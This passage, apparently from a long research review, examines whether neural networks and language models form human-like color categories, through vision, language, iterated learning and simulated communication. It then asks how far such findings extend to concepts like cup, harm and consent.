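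They repeated this many times with the bands in slightly different places. The switching points should move with the bands if the network represented hue as a smooth continuum, and stay in place if it had categories. Most moved little, and about seven borders appeared in roughly the same places regardless of the bands. The researchers also simulated both possibilities, and the network's results overlapped by 74% with those of a network trained directly on color categories and by 48% with what moving borders would produce. The network therefore seems to have categories, though less strict ones than a network that learned them directly.

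As a check, the researchers started with random sets of seven borders and kept those whose color groups the network learned most easily. This search arrived at nearly the same borders, except for the one between green and turquoise. Ten people then did a similar matching task on a tablet. Their borders were in broadly similar places to the network's, and green was the widest category for both. The human comparison is limited because two of the ten people were study authors and the test used only the most vivid hues a screen can show.

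The strongest evidence that the task matters comes from a second network with the same design, trained on the same images but only to tell natural scenes from artificial ones. It also had some stable borders, but they didn't divide the hues the way people do. The screen colors and network design can't explain this difference, because they were the same for both networks. However, the researchers also found that the distribution of colors in the photographs may explain some of the borders.

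### What language adds

Akbarinia (2025), in *Exploring the categorical nature of colour perception*, compared CLIP with networks trained only on images. He trained a linear probe on random colors to pick the odd color out of four images. He then tested it with two copies of a chip and two focal colors, such as the best examples of green and blue. If the probe picked the blue as the odd one out, he counted the chip as closer to green for that network. He repeated this with all 28 pairs of eight focal colors to assign each chip a category.

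The table shows how often the categories matched human data for 209 chips:

| Method | Match with people |
|---|---|
| Nearest focal color by red, green and blue values | 68% |
| Networks trained only to recognize objects, best result | 76% |
| CLIP, image layers only, best result | 89% |
| CLIP, choosing among eight written color names | 95% |

Akbarinia's figures don't fully support the conclusion that vision alone accounts for about 80% of human color categories and language for the rest. Plain distances between pixel values match people on 68% of the chips, and so does one of the two object-recognition networks, so learning to recognize objects added at most 8 percentage points. When Akbarinia counted only the most confident answers, however, the score for plain distances fell by about two-thirds while the networks' scores hardly changed, so the networks seem to have sharper categories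 than the pixel values do.

The 13-point gap between the object networks and CLIP's image layers may not come from language alone either, because CLIP also learned from far more images, which covered a wider range of subjects. A fair test would be to train two networks on the same images, one with captions and one without.

The test also supplied the number of categories and the best example of each, so the networks only had to decide which example each chip was closest to. The 209 chips are the ones that had a clear category in two earlier studies, so the 95% score, like the high scores on the 111 easy chips, is weak evidence about boundaries.

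*Alignment and Refinement* (Gokan and Shapiro, 2026) separates vision from language in a different way, by comparing 21 networks, some trained with language and some without. It measures how well each layer of a network distinguishes neighboring hues. Neighboring hues that a network distinguishes poorly probably belong to the same category. In the first layer, both kinds of network tended to have categories centered on cyan, magenta and yellow. Language made the networks agree with one another sooner in training and kept their categories more stable from layer to layer. It strengthened weak distinctions that were already present without it, but didn't create new categories.

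This fits Akbarinia's results, in which CLIP mostly improved on a division that the vision-only networks already had. But so far Gokan and Shapiro have published only a short summary, without figures or a comparison with people. Only one of their three early categories, yellow, is centered on the best example of a basic English color term, so the first layers may just reflect how screens encode color.

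### Object labels as human categories

A network trained to recognize objects could learn some human color categories from its labels, even though the labels don't mention color. People chose the 1,000 kinds of object and labeled the photographs. If the labels separate lemons from oranges, the network benefits from separating yellow from orange. People may have separate words for these fruits partly for the same reasons they have separate words for the colors.

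De Vries and colleagues accept that assigning a label could count as a kind of communication, but they point out that the network communicates only about objects. People also labeled the scenes for their scene network as natural or artificial, yet that network's color categories were not human-like. This is some evidence that learning from human labels isn't enough by itself, although two scene labels carry much less information about human concepts than 1,000 object labels do.

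A second experiment by Akbarinia gives better evidence. He tested 24 networks with the same design, each trained for a different task on the same four million images, mostly of indoor scenes. Their best match with human color categories ranged from 16% to 82%. Networks that classified objects or scenes were near the top. Those trained to find edges in the flat image were close to chance, but a network trained to find edges in three-dimensional space had human-like categories. Others trained on three-dimensional tasks, such as estimating depth, had moderately human-like ones. Distances and edges are facts about a scene, not human concepts, so it seems a network can develop fairly human-like color categories without learning named classes.

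This still doesn't remove all human influence. People choose the colors of furniture, walls and curtains, and they photograph what interests them. A network trained on indoor scenes could pick up human preferences from the colors themselves.

Networks that learn without labels offer another test. *Exploring internal representation of self-supervised networks* (2025) reports that the groups such networks form for objects correspond well to broad English categories, and suggests that the categories of language may come partly from differences that vision already makes easy to detect. *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences* (2025) compared networks with human similarity judgments of 1,854 objects. Networks trained without labels formed broad groups like people's but matched human judgments poorly on individual objects, while CLIP models did well on both.

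The closest evidence for colors comes from Igali and Shamoi, whose label-free encoders matched COLIBRI's categories about as well as those trained with labels or captions. This suggests that labels aren't necessary for the level of agreement they found, but that level was low, and sorting the chips by their CIELAB coordinates alone might match the categories as well. Akbarinia's results also make this less clear, because his networks trained to reproduce or clean up images did not develop human-like categories, even though the masked autoencoders have a related task. Filling in a large missing area may require a network to recognize what is in the image, whereas copying the image does not.

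Vision alone also can't determine which boundaries a particular community uses. A single network trained only on images has no information about which language its users speak, so it can't match both the Himba and the British participants tested by Wakui and colleagues where the two groups' boundaries differ. De Vries and colleagues propose training networks on images from different cultures to see whether the networks' boundaries move toward those of the local language. If they did, differences in what people see and use could explain some of the differences in how they name colors.

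## Whether models copy human categories or arrive at them by learning and communication

A model that calls our blue-green chip "green" may just be imitating web pages where people used that word for similar color codes. It could also have a learning bias, a general tendency to group colors as people do, and so form human-like categories for words it has never seen. Or human-like categories could come from the pressure to communicate, because a listener can find the right color more easily if each word covers similar colors.

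Invented words help separate these explanations, because a model can't have learned from the web which colors are "tovo" or "feglu". If a model only imitates text, it should not favor any particular grouping of colors under these words. If it has a learning bias, its categories should become orderly as it generalizes from examples, even if it never has to communicate. If communication produces the order, it should appear mainly when a speaker and a listener have to understand each other.

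Imitation could still produce order if a model recognized the colors, treated "tovo" as a new name for green, and reused the English boundary.

### How iterated learning works

In an iterated-learning experiment, a learner studies some examples and then answers questions about new cases. Some of those answers become the next learner's examples, as in a game of telephone. Each learner sees only a few examples and has to guess the rest, so the guesses that learners tend to make accumulate along the chain.

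In 2007, Thomas Griffiths and Michael Kalish showed that such a chain can reveal what learners expect before they see any examples. Their result assumes that all learners give each possible language L the same prior probability p(L), update it correctly from their examples d, and adopt a language with probability p(L|d). If the languages of one generation follow the prior, the probability that the next learner adopts a language L′ is

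Σ₍L₎ p(L) Σ₍d₎ p(d|L) p(L′|d) = Σ₍d₎ p(d) p(L′|d) = p(L′)

The next generation therefore follows the prior too, and under these conditions a chain approaches the prior wherever it starts.

Suppose one language groups the chip 7.5BG 6/8 with the greens and another groups it with the blues, and learners give the green grouping a prior probability of 60%. Each learner sees one example, which fits the teacher's language 80% of the time. If the first teacher groups the chip with the blues, the probability that a learner groups it with the greens is 39% after one generation, 53% after two and 57% after three, and it then approaches the prior of 60%.

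The result changes if learners always adopt the more probable language. Here, each language would then appear half the time in the long run, which hides the bias. If each example fit the teacher's language only 55% of the time, learners would group the chip with the greens whatever they saw, so a 60% preference would become universal. Baronchelli and colleagues mention research showing that cultural transmission can magnify weak biases in this way. The languages at the end of a chain therefore don't reliably show how strong a bias is.

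The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Iterated Learning* notes that most models and experiments assume all learners are alike, and that the effect of mixing learners with different biases is an open question. People surely differ, but a chain that uses the same language model in every generation comes close to meeting this assumption.

### Chains of people

Xu, Dowman and Griffiths (2013), in *Cultural transmission results in convergence towards colour term universals*, ran a cultural transmission experiment with people. They started 20 chains by randomly assigning invented words to 330 color chips. There were four chains for each vocabulary size from two to six words, and each chain lasted 13 generations. Each participant studied a small set of labeled colors and then named all 330. Over the generations, the categories became more regular and more like those in the World Color Survey.

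In *Iterated language learning is shaped by a drive for optimizing lossy compression*, Imel, Culbertson and colleagues (2025) found that these chains also converged to systems close to the efficiency limit set by the Information Bottleneck (IB) model. The participants had no one to communicate with, so learning alone seems able to produce efficient categories.

Carlsson and colleagues describe a disagreement about what learning contributes. Carstensen and others analyzed the same chains in 2015 and found that the systems had become more informative. In 2020, Carr and others argued that learners favor simplicity, not informativeness. Simplicity and informativeness can be hard to tell apart because simple categories tend to be compact, and compact categories are informative.

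The human chains don't rule out imitation either. The participants already had their own color words, so someone who saw "tovo" on three greens could have reused the boundary of "green".

### Chains of language models

Imel and Zaslavsky repeated the experiment with four of the models that did best in their English test: Gemini 2.0, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. For chains with two to six words, they started from the same random examples as Xu and colleagues. They added chains with 14 words for comparison with English.

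The prompt listed three numbers as the "features" of each item, followed by an invented label such as "Narp" or "Zarn", and never mentioned color. The model saw six examples per word, 12 to 84 in total, and then labeled all 330 chips one at a time. A random sample of its answers became the examples for the next generation. The prompt also included the model's ten latest answers, as a rough substitute for short-term memory. Without them, chains more often ended up with one word for all the chips.

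All four models' systems became more efficient and more similar to human languages, and they came close to the IB limit after about four generations. But only Gemini's chains covered the full range of complexity found in human languages. The other three models ended up with systems at the low end of that range.

Being close to the efficiency limit means little when a system has very few words. A system that uses the same word for all colors has no complexity and no accuracy, which puts it exactly on the limit, so a chain can approach the limit just by losing words. When Imel and Zaslavsky ran 20 chains with four smaller models, 19 collapsed into one word and would therefore count as perfectly efficient. The other kept two words.

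Imel and Zaslavsky therefore also rotated the final systems around the hue circle. Gemini's systems became significantly less efficient and less like human languages when rotated, so their boundaries were at hues where human languages tend to have them. The results for the other three models were less conclusive.

In the 14-word chains, a very simple learner also served as a comparison for the models. It gives each chip the label of the example with the closest sRGB values. Gemini's color-naming systems were more efficient than this learner's and more like human languages. The other three models' systems were significantly less like human languages than the simple learner's.

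These three models may have the bias but not enough memory for the task. Before each generation named the chips, Imel and Zaslavsky tested whether the model could reproduce the labels in the examples it was given. All four models got about 80% or more right with up to six words, but only Gemini sometimes reached that level with 14. A model that can't recall 84 examples accurately will pass on errors to the next generation, whatever categories it favors.

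The way models choose their answers also makes it hard to infer a prior from the chains. For the three models with public weights, Imel and Zaslavsky used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely answers more likely. Sampling this way falls between adopting a language in proportion to its probability and always adopting the most probable one, so these chains may exaggerate the models' preferences.

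Gemini's chains were also more efficient and closer to the WCS languages than the human chains were. This may be partly because Gemini's answers vary less than people's, which may also partly explain a naming score above the human level.

### Whether the models recognized the colors

Imel and Zaslavsky conclude that the models are not merely mimicking their training data. But three numbers between 0 and 1 are a common way to write a color, so a model such as Gemini might recognize [0, 0.65, 0.65] as teal even when the numbers are labeled "features".

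Two details suggest that it matters whether the models recognize the numbers as colors. Imel and Zaslavsky used sRGB values in the chains because the models had named colors poorly from CIELAB coordinates. If the models treated the numbers as abstract features, CIELAB should work at least as well, because colors that look similar have similar coordinates in it. Gemini's advantage over the simple learner may also come from having already learned which colors look alike to people, which sRGB distances show only roughly, or it may come from generalizing better from a small random sample.

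One way to find out would be to swap the first and third numbers in every code. The distances between chips would stay the same, so a model that relied only on distances should group the chips as before. But our blue-green chip would become [0.65, 0.65, 0], the code for a dark yellow, and a model that recognized color codes would move its boundaries to fit the new colors.

Even if Gemini recognized the colors, it did more than rename English categories. With six words or fewer, it had to combine categories that English keeps separate, and some of its naming systems resembled that of Mayoruna, an Amazonian language. Still, Gemini's training text contains a lot of information about which colors are similar. A language model's bias can come from its training text, so imitation and learning bias are not fully separate explanations. Imel and Zaslavsky say the origin of the bias is unclear and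 could be the training data, instruction tuning or the size of the model.

Imel and Zaslavsky also tested items with no everyday names, using 64 circles in eight sizes, each with a line inside pointing at one of eight angles. Gemini did poorly when given the size and angle as two numbers. The researchers think this is because no text online connects such numbers with how a circle looks. Their explanation implies that familiarity with color codes helped in the main experiment.

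When Gemini received pictures of the circles instead, its categories became more compact over the generations, and the boundaries depended on both size and angle. This is better evidence of a general learning bias, because English has no ready-made words for these categories. However, Imel and Zaslavsky show only four chains, all from one model with four labels, and did not test whether the categories were efficient.

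### Networks that had to communicate

Before running these chains with language models, researchers studied small neural networks that invented their own color words. These networks had never read any text, so they could not have copied human words.

Kågebäck, Carlsson and colleagues (2020), in *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication*, trained pairs of networks to play a game. The speaker received a color chip's CIELAB coordinates, with random noise added, and sent one of up to 50 signals. The listener guessed the chip, and both networks received a larger reward the closer the guess was to the original. Pairs trained with more noise used fewer different signals.

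The networks' systems were about as efficient as human languages with the same number of words, but they had quite different boundaries. The table shows the average Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) between pairs of WCS languages, between those languages and the networks, and between the languages and a computer program that simply grouped chips by their similarity in CIELAB:

| Number of words | Two human languages | Human language and networks | Human language and CIELAB grouping |
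|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.70 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 0.48 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| 7 | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.41 |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| 11 | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

The program involved no communication, yet it matched human languages better than the networks did at every vocabulary size. The design of the game may partly explain the networks' weaker match. To get systems with only three or four words, Kågebäck and colleagues had to add so much noise that it may have obscured much of the color information.

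In 2021, Chaabouni and colleagues used a simpler game with two neural networks. The speaker saw one color chip and chose one of 1,024 words, and the listener had to pick that chip out of two. The networks were rewarded only when the listener picked correctly. They could have used a different word for every chip, but their naming systems had a complexity of only 0.84 to 2.8 bits, almost the same range as human languages.

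These systems were less complex than perfect play required. In one version of the game, the two chips always differed by at least the median distance between chips. Chaabouni and colleagues found that a system with a complexity of 3.75 bits would have let the listener choose correctly every time. The most successful networks used 2.68-bit systems and were right 98.8% of the time.

Chaabouni and colleagues traced this simplicity to the use of separate words. They changed the training so that the speaker could send a blend of several words, which can vary continuously and so convey fine detail about a shade. The more continuous the messages were in training, the more complex the resulting systems became, and the most continuous messages also led to clearly less efficient systems. When the speaker used single words, giving it a larger network made its system simpler, so the simplicity did not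 come from the network being too small.

Chaabouni and colleagues conclude that efficient color categories do not depend on specific biological constraints of humans. Their networks were designed without such constraints, but the input still reflected human biology because CIELAB is based on human vision. *Perceptual constraints on colours induce the universality of linguistic colour categorisation* compared simulated speakers that had human-like color perception with others whose perception was randomized. The two groups developed different categories through much the same social process. Communication can therefore make a system efficient for a given kind of perception, but where the boundaries fall depends partly on how the speakers perceive color.

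### Learning and communication together

Gyevnar, Dagan and colleagues (2022), in *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning*, questioned whether communication is necessary. They simulated a learner that gradually picked up each WCS language from colors paired with words. Its system stayed close to the efficiency limit from its first crude categories to the finished language, although the learner never communicated with anyone.

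This learner spreads each new example to similar colors, which tends to produce compact categories. But it wasn't specifically biased toward efficient languages, since it could also learn inefficient, randomly generated systems as long as their categories were roughly convex. None of its intermediate systems was more efficient than the language it was learning. Learning of this kind can preserve an efficient language but doesn't explain how the language became efficient.

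Carlsson and colleagues tested learning and communication separately and together. In each generation, a new speaker network learned from 300 examples produced by the previous speaker. The speaker and a new listener then played a color game for a shared reward, and the speaker produced the examples for the next generation. This continued for up to 250 generations.

With learning alone, the systems were fairly efficient but often too simple, and about 6% ended up with a single word. With communication alone, many were more complex than any WCS language. With both, all the systems fell within the range of human complexity, even when the networks had 100 words available. *Compression and communication in the cultural evolution of linguistic structure* gives a similar account of linguistic structure in general, in which learning favors languages that are easy to compress and communication favors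 more expressive ones.

The chains of Gemma, Llama and Qwen fit this pattern, because they involved learning without communication and ended in simple systems. Gemini's chains fit it less well, because they also had no communication but kept the full human range of complexity. Communication may therefore be one way to stop a vocabulary from shrinking, and a better memory for examples may be another.

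Combining learning and communication also made systems more human-like. Carlsson and colleagues started some chains from the artificial systems that were efficient but unlike any WCS language. On average, the Normalized Information Distance (NID) to the most similar WCS language fell from 0.38 to 0.25. The chains also matched real three-word languages better than the IB model did. Most ended in systems like those of real three-word languages, while a smaller group ended near the system the IB model favors.

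Tucker, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Human-Like Emergent Communication via Utility, Informativeness, and Complexity*, built these pressures directly into the training. Their networks maximized

λ_U × utility − λ_I × misunderstanding − λ_C × complexity

Utility is success at the task, which was again to pick the correct color from two. Misunderstanding is the difference between the color the speaker meant and the listener's reconstruction of it. The three λ values set how much each term counts.

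The words that work best for a task can differ from those that make a speaker best understood. Tucker and colleagues give the example of a passenger who helps an inattentive driver steer straight. If the passenger has only two words, "straight" and "veering" suit this task best. "Left" and "right" would convey more about the angle of the wheel and be useful for other tasks, but would not separate driving straight from veering.

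As Tucker and colleagues gradually increased the penalty on complexity, the networks merged color categories and passed through systems similar to those of several human languages. The average distance between a WCS language and the most similar of these systems was 0.15, compared with 0.18 for the optimal systems of the IB model and 0.42 and 0.38 for two kinds of network trained on task success alone.

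The comparison somewhat favors the new method, because it generates systems at many levels of complexity and so has more chances to come close to each language. The networks trained on success alone varied only in vocabulary size. The new method's high efficiency is also less surprising than the efficiency found in the earlier studies, because its networks were trained to be informative and simple. Still, the result suggests that rewarding success at one narrow task is a poor way to get human-like words.

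### Communication can move words away from English

The networks in these experiments invented their own words. In *Modeling Human-Like Color Naming Behavior in Context*, Zhang, Ürker and colleagues (2026) started with networks that had already learned English color words from about 12,400 rounds of a game between people, in which a listener has to pick the right color out of three. A speaker network and a listener network then played the game with each other, which raised their success rate from 87% to 94% but also changed what their words meant.

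After training on human examples, the networks' typical color for each word was about 10 CIELAB units from people's. After playing with a single listener, it was about 40 units away, which is more than the distance between our blue-green chip and gray. The categories also broke up into scattered pieces. Zhang and colleagues measured convexity as the share of colors within a category's outer limits that actually have its name. It fell from 0.60 to 0.24, compared with 0.32 for people. (The human figure is low partly because people in the game chose their words to suit the other colors on the screen.)

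Scattered categories can work well between two partners who have learned the same habits. If the speaker uses "green" for most greens and also for a few pinks, a listener who has adapted to this will usually pick the right color, but someone else would be confused.

Zhang and colleagues therefore tried having the speaker play with several listeners in turn. They also repeated the examples of rare color words in the first stage of training until each word had at least 100. With 30 listeners and these extra examples, convexity rose to 0.37, and they considered this combination the most human-like overall. Raising the minimum to 200 examples lowered convexity to 0.26, perhaps because the networks then used more words and made finer distinctions.

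Categories could become more regular while moving further from English. Without extra examples of rare words, going from one listener to 30 raised convexity from 0.24 to 0.31, but it also increased the distance from people's typical colors from about 40 units to 49. Adding the examples reduced this distance, to about 28 units at the higher level, so the additional English data kept the words closer to English. The listeners were all networks, and training included no reward for being understood by a person.

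Similar pressures on learning and communication can thus produce color systems in people, and human-like ones in small networks and perhaps in language models. But these pressures don't determine which system results. The same process led Carlsson and colleagues' networks to two different three-word systems, and it led Gemini to systems of very different complexity, depending on the number of words and the random examples it started with. A model can learn a particular community's boundaries only from how that community uses words.

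Imitation is therefore the most useful of the three for a customer who wants green curtains. A model that exactly copied how English speakers use "green" would find the right curtains, even if it had no bias toward efficient categories.

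## How far results on color carry over to other concepts

People depend on AI models to apply many words besides color names. A customer may ask a store's AI assistant for cups, a company may tell a model not to help with anything harmful, and a hospital may use a model to check whether patients consented to a study. Color is unusually easy to study, and what makes it easy is partly or wholly missing for "cup", "harm" and "consent".

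### What makes color a favorable case

Color has only three dimensions, so a grid of 330 chips can cover the most vivid colors. Researchers can test "cup" in a similar way. *Finding Fuzziness in Neural Network Models of Language Processing* (2021) summarizes an experiment in which the linguist William Labov showed people drawings of cups, mugs and bowls. The participants named typical shapes consistently but disagreed about intermediate ones, such as a vessel too tall for a bowl and too wide for a cup, much as English speakers disagree about blue-green. But cups also differ in their handles, material and use. Covering every combination of ten such features, with five steps each, would require almost 10 million drawings. For "harm" and "consent", people don't agree on which features matter.

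CIELAB also measures distances between colors independently of their names. There is no standard space of this kind for containers. For consent, a researcher could write stories in which deception and pressure increase in steps, but would have nothing like CIELAB to measure whether a lie about side effects is as far from honest agreement as a mild threat is.

Most people's eyes respond to light in much the same way, so two people who name a color chip differently probably differ mainly in how they use the words. People also have similar hands and mouths for cups to fit, though they grow up with different containers. Disagreements about harm can have many more sources. For *PluriHarms* (2026), 100 people gave 15,000 ratings of how harmful 150 prompts were. Their education and experience of toxic content helped explain their disagreements, and the effect of such traits depended on the prompt.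 *Just a strange pic* (2025) points out that researchers who ask people to rate images for "harm to others" typically don't say who the others are, so two people may rate the same image differently because one imagined children and the other adults.

Finally, researchers have color names from 110 languages for the same set of chips. *Everybody Likes to Sleep* (2025) compares names for objects in 30 languages, but studies of this kind usually show people one picture of each concept, so they reveal what people call a typical cup but not where cups end and bowls begin. Moral terms are harder still to compare because a story about consent, unlike a color chip, has to be translated, and the translator's words for "agree" and "allow" may already differ in meaning from the original ones. Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik (2026) note in *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* that it is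 often hard to say when two words have exactly the same meaning, even within one language.

Some of the methods carry over more easily than the results. The name match, the Adjusted Rand Index (ARI) and 1 − NID require only a shared set of items and the names that people and a model give them, so they would work for drawings of cups or stories about consent. Efficiency loss also requires a measure of how similar the items are.

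### Efficient names for containers and animals

*Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (Zaslavsky, Regier and colleagues, 2019) tested whether the Information Bottleneck (IB) model fits names for things other than colors. The study used the names that 32 Dutch speakers, 30 French speakers and 30 bilinguals had given to 192 pictures of household containers. In place of CIELAB, it measured the similarity of two containers by how often 65 Dutch speakers had sorted their pictures into the same pile.

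The table compares the real naming systems with versions in which the researchers shuffled the containers, so that each pattern of names went with a random container:

| Naming system | Efficiency loss | Distance from the best system |
|---|---|---|
| Dutch, monolingual speakers | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Dutch, bilingual speakers | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Dutch, shuffled | 0.29 | 0.59 |
| French, monolingual speakers | 0.18 | 0.11 |
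| French, bilingual speakers | 0.17 | 0.09 |
| French, shuffled | 0.31 | 0.56 |

The losses for the real systems are close to the average of 0.18 for color. Both languages also did better than all their shuffled versions, but shuffling is an easy test because it scatters each name over unrelated containers. Rotating a color system keeps neighboring chips together, and a similar test for containers would be more convincing. Dutch and French are also closely related, and all the similarity judgments came from Dutch speakers. As with color, efficiency doesn't predict every boundary. French separates *bouteille* from *flacon*, and so do the model's best systems for both languages, but Dutch has no matching distinction.

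For animals, the comparison was much coarser. In 1984 Cecil Brown proposed, from data on 144 languages, that languages first add general words for fish, birds and snakes, and later add words for mammals and for "wugs" (worms and bugs). Zaslavsky and colleagues calculated efficient systems from 757 features that Dutch speakers had listed for 113 kinds of animal. These systems separated fish first, then wugs, then birds from mammals. They had no category for snakes, and wugs appeared earlier than in Brown's order. Zaslavsky and colleagues suggest that the Western origin of the features may explain the differences. The efficiency account seems to apply beyond color, but the evidence for containers and animals is much thinner than the evidence for color.

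Steinert-Threlkeld and Szymanik also review work that uses efficiency and ease of learning to explain more abstract words, including quantifiers such as "some" and "most". Logic provides some of what CIELAB provides for color, because it lets researchers list the possible meanings of these words exactly and compare them. For example, "most cups are blue" is true if more of the cups are blue than not. "Harm" and "consent" are also abstract, but they have no agreed definition of this kind.

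### Similarities among objects

*Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, by Takahashi and colleagues, is the strongest comparison of networks and people on everyday objects. It compares 24 trained networks with human judgments of 1,854 objects, based on 4.7 million choices of the odd one out among three pictures. It uses Gromov-Wasserstein matching, which matches objects between networks and people without using the objects' labels.

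The best CLIP models matched about 20% of the objects correctly, and one reached 26%. Random matching would get about 0.05% right. Some networks trained on labeled images reached about 10%, while those trained on images without labels did no better than chance. When a match only had to fall in the right one of 20 broad categories, such as animals or tools, the best CLIP models scored about 50%, compared with about 15% by chance.

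Most of the label-free networks still formed broad groups of objects that resembled people's about as closely as those of networks trained with labels. An ordinary correlation between the tables of similarities doesn't show the difference in detail, because it was about 0.4 for most networks of both kinds. The human task may also favor networks that learned from language. Takahashi and colleagues note that choosing the odd one out of three objects encourages people to compare what the objects are, not just how they look.

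Results on color would have been a poor guide to how models judge objects. Masked autoencoders agreed best with graded color categories in Igali and Shamoi's test. But the object similarities of the masked autoencoder that Takahashi and colleagues tested correlated at only about 0.1 with people's, compared with about 0.5 for CLIP models, and it didn't form human-like groups. Keeping track of exact pixel values may help a network with shades of green without helping it much to recognize that a cup is like a mug.

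### Categories inside language models

*From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer et al., 2025; ICLR 2026) compared how more than 40 language models group items with how people do, using human categories such as furniture and birds. The 1,049 items, in 34 categories, came from three psychology studies of the 1970s in which people had rated how typical each item was of its category. The researchers took each model's embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the items internally, and grouped them with k-means, an algorithm that gathers nearby points into a chosen number of clusters.

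The clusters agreed fairly well with the human categories. Adjusted mutual information (AMI), a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, reached about 0.55 in the models' best layers. BERT-large, with 340 million parameters, reached 0.60 and matched or outperformed models 100 times its size.

The models did worse on typicality. People consider a robin a more typical bird than a penguin, so Shani and colleagues checked whether the embedding of "robin" was closer to that of "bird" than the embedding of "penguin" was. For most models, the correlation between this closeness and people's typicality ratings was below 0.2. BERT had one of the highest, at 0.38.

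The agreement on membership is weak evidence about boundaries. A model can score well by separating birds from furniture, however it classifies a rug, which some people would count as furniture and others wouldn't. One of the three original studies also recorded how certain people were that each item belonged to its category, so researchers could use those data to test borderline cases directly.

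The typicality result may partly reflect the method, since a model could correctly rate robins as more typical birds than penguins when asked, even if the distances between its embeddings don't show the difference. Shani and colleagues also had to leave out closed models such as GPT-5 because their analysis required the models' embeddings. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) reaches a more favorable conclusion, that learning to predict text is enough to produce human-like representations of concepts.

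### Two different uses of the Information Bottleneck

Shani and colleagues also conclude that language models compress concepts more efficiently than people do, and that human categories look inefficient by comparison. This seems to contradict the finding that human color names are close to optimal, but the two calculations measure different things:

| | Color naming | *From Tokens to Thoughts* |
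|---|---|---|
| What is compressed | A speaker's idea of a color, into a word | An item, into a category |
| What should be preserved | Information about the actual color | Closeness to the other items in the category |
| Source of the distances | CIELAB, which approximates human vision | Each model's own embeddings |

Shani and colleagues acknowledge that they had nothing to play the role of the actual color, so they replaced accuracy with a measure of spread:

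L = I(X;C) + β × (average squared distance of items from the center of their category)

Here X is the item, C is its category, and a low L counts as efficient. They set β to 1.

This favors the models' clusters, because k-means searches for the clusters with the least spread in the same embeddings that the score uses. Suppose a model places four animals on a line, with robin at 1, bat at 2, penguin at 9 and seal at 10, perhaps because texts about flying differ from texts about swimming. K-means pairs the robin with the bat and the penguin with the seal, while people pair the two birds and the two mammals. Both groupings have a complexity of 1 bit, but the average squared distance is 0.25 for k-means and 16 for people, so L is 1.25 for k-means and 17 for people. If the distances came from people's similarity judgments instead, with robin and penguin at 1 and 2 and bat and seal at 9 and 10,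 the two groupings would swap scores.

The result therefore shows that human categories fit the models' embeddings less well than clusters computed from those embeddings do, but not that the categories are inefficient for people. A study more like the color studies would base the distances on human judgments, as Zaslavsky and colleagues did for containers.

### Whether failure on color predicts failure elsewhere

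Models that fail on color may also fail on harder concepts, such as "harm". The web has many examples of color codes next to color names, yet most of the 39 models Imel and Zaslavsky tested could not reproduce the English color-naming system. Models have no comparable set of labeled examples for "harm", and people agree less about what counts as harm.

But a text model has never seen a color, so its errors may come from a lack of vision and imply little about concepts that people learn mostly through language. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found some support for this in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini to rate about 4,400 words on the same scales people had used, and checked whether each model agreed with individual people as closely as people agreed with one another. In 16 of 28 comparisons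 on scales such as emotional arousal, they found no evidence that the model fell short. The same was true of only 4 of 24 comparisons for the senses and 2 of 20 for movements of the body. The models that had also learned from images came closer to people on scales related to vision.

Models also differ from people on abstract concepts, which suggests that missing senses are not the whole problem. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, what came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. It sorted the answers into four types: senses and movement, feelings and internal states, social content, and plain word associations. It then compared how often each type came up for each noun in the models' answers and in people's. The best model's correlation with people was 0.37, while two groups of people would have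 correlated at about 0.97. The models gave more word associations and fewer feelings than people did, and larger models were not reliably better.

The same models did much better when asked to rate how strongly a word relates to a named dimension, such as emotion or morality. The best reached 0.76, compared with about 0.89 for people. Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the models have much of the relevant knowledge but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. But what a word brings to mind is different from what it applies to. Two people might still agree on which verdicts are just, even if one associates "justice" with other words and the other associates it with anger.

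Models that accept images still misname many color chips, so a lack of vision also can't explain all the errors on color. A missing sense need not be a permanent obstacle either, since one study described in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* found that training models further on some of people's sensory ratings can substantially improve the models' own ratings. Failure on color is therefore a good reason to test a model on other concepts, but it doesn't reliably predict the results.

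### Success on color and contested moral terms

A model that named every color chip as English speakers do would show that it can learn a boundary from many examples of ordinary use. That would be encouraging for "cup", because ordinary use also settles what that word means. It would be weak evidence for "harm" or "consent", both because those concepts have more dimensions and because ordinary use doesn't settle what they mean.

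People rarely have a reason to argue about whether a curtain is green, but they often do about whether someone consented, because the answer can decide who is to blame. The examples a model learns from will include many such arguments, so a model that copies how people use "consent" may copy one side's case.

Ordinary use may also be the wrong target. *Commonsense Consent* (Sommers, 2020) found that most laypeople think a person can consent even when deceived, which contradicts the prevailing theories of consent. *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent* (Demaree-Cotton and Sommers, 2021) found that people consistently treat consent as valid if the person giving it is capable of making autonomous decisions, whether or not they used that capacity in that case. Because these judgments are consistent, a model could learn the ordinary concept of consent quite accurately.

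Suppose a model drew the boundary of consent where most people do, and a hospital used it to find patients who had not consented to a study. If a recruiter had lied to a patient about the study's purpose, the model might count the patient's agreement as consent, as many laypeople would, while an ethics board would not. "Green" is the right English word for a chip if most English speakers call it green, but the ethics board can reasonably say that a deceived patient did not consent even if most people say the patient did.

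## Which population's boundaries a model should match

The way people ordinarily use the word "green" can settle whether a curtain is green, but only after we decide whose usage counts. An English speaker, a Russian speaker and a Vietnamese speaker could each sort the same curtains by color, correctly by their own language's standards, and end up with different piles. A model that names or finds colors for all three needs a way to choose between these standards.

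### No single set of human boundaries

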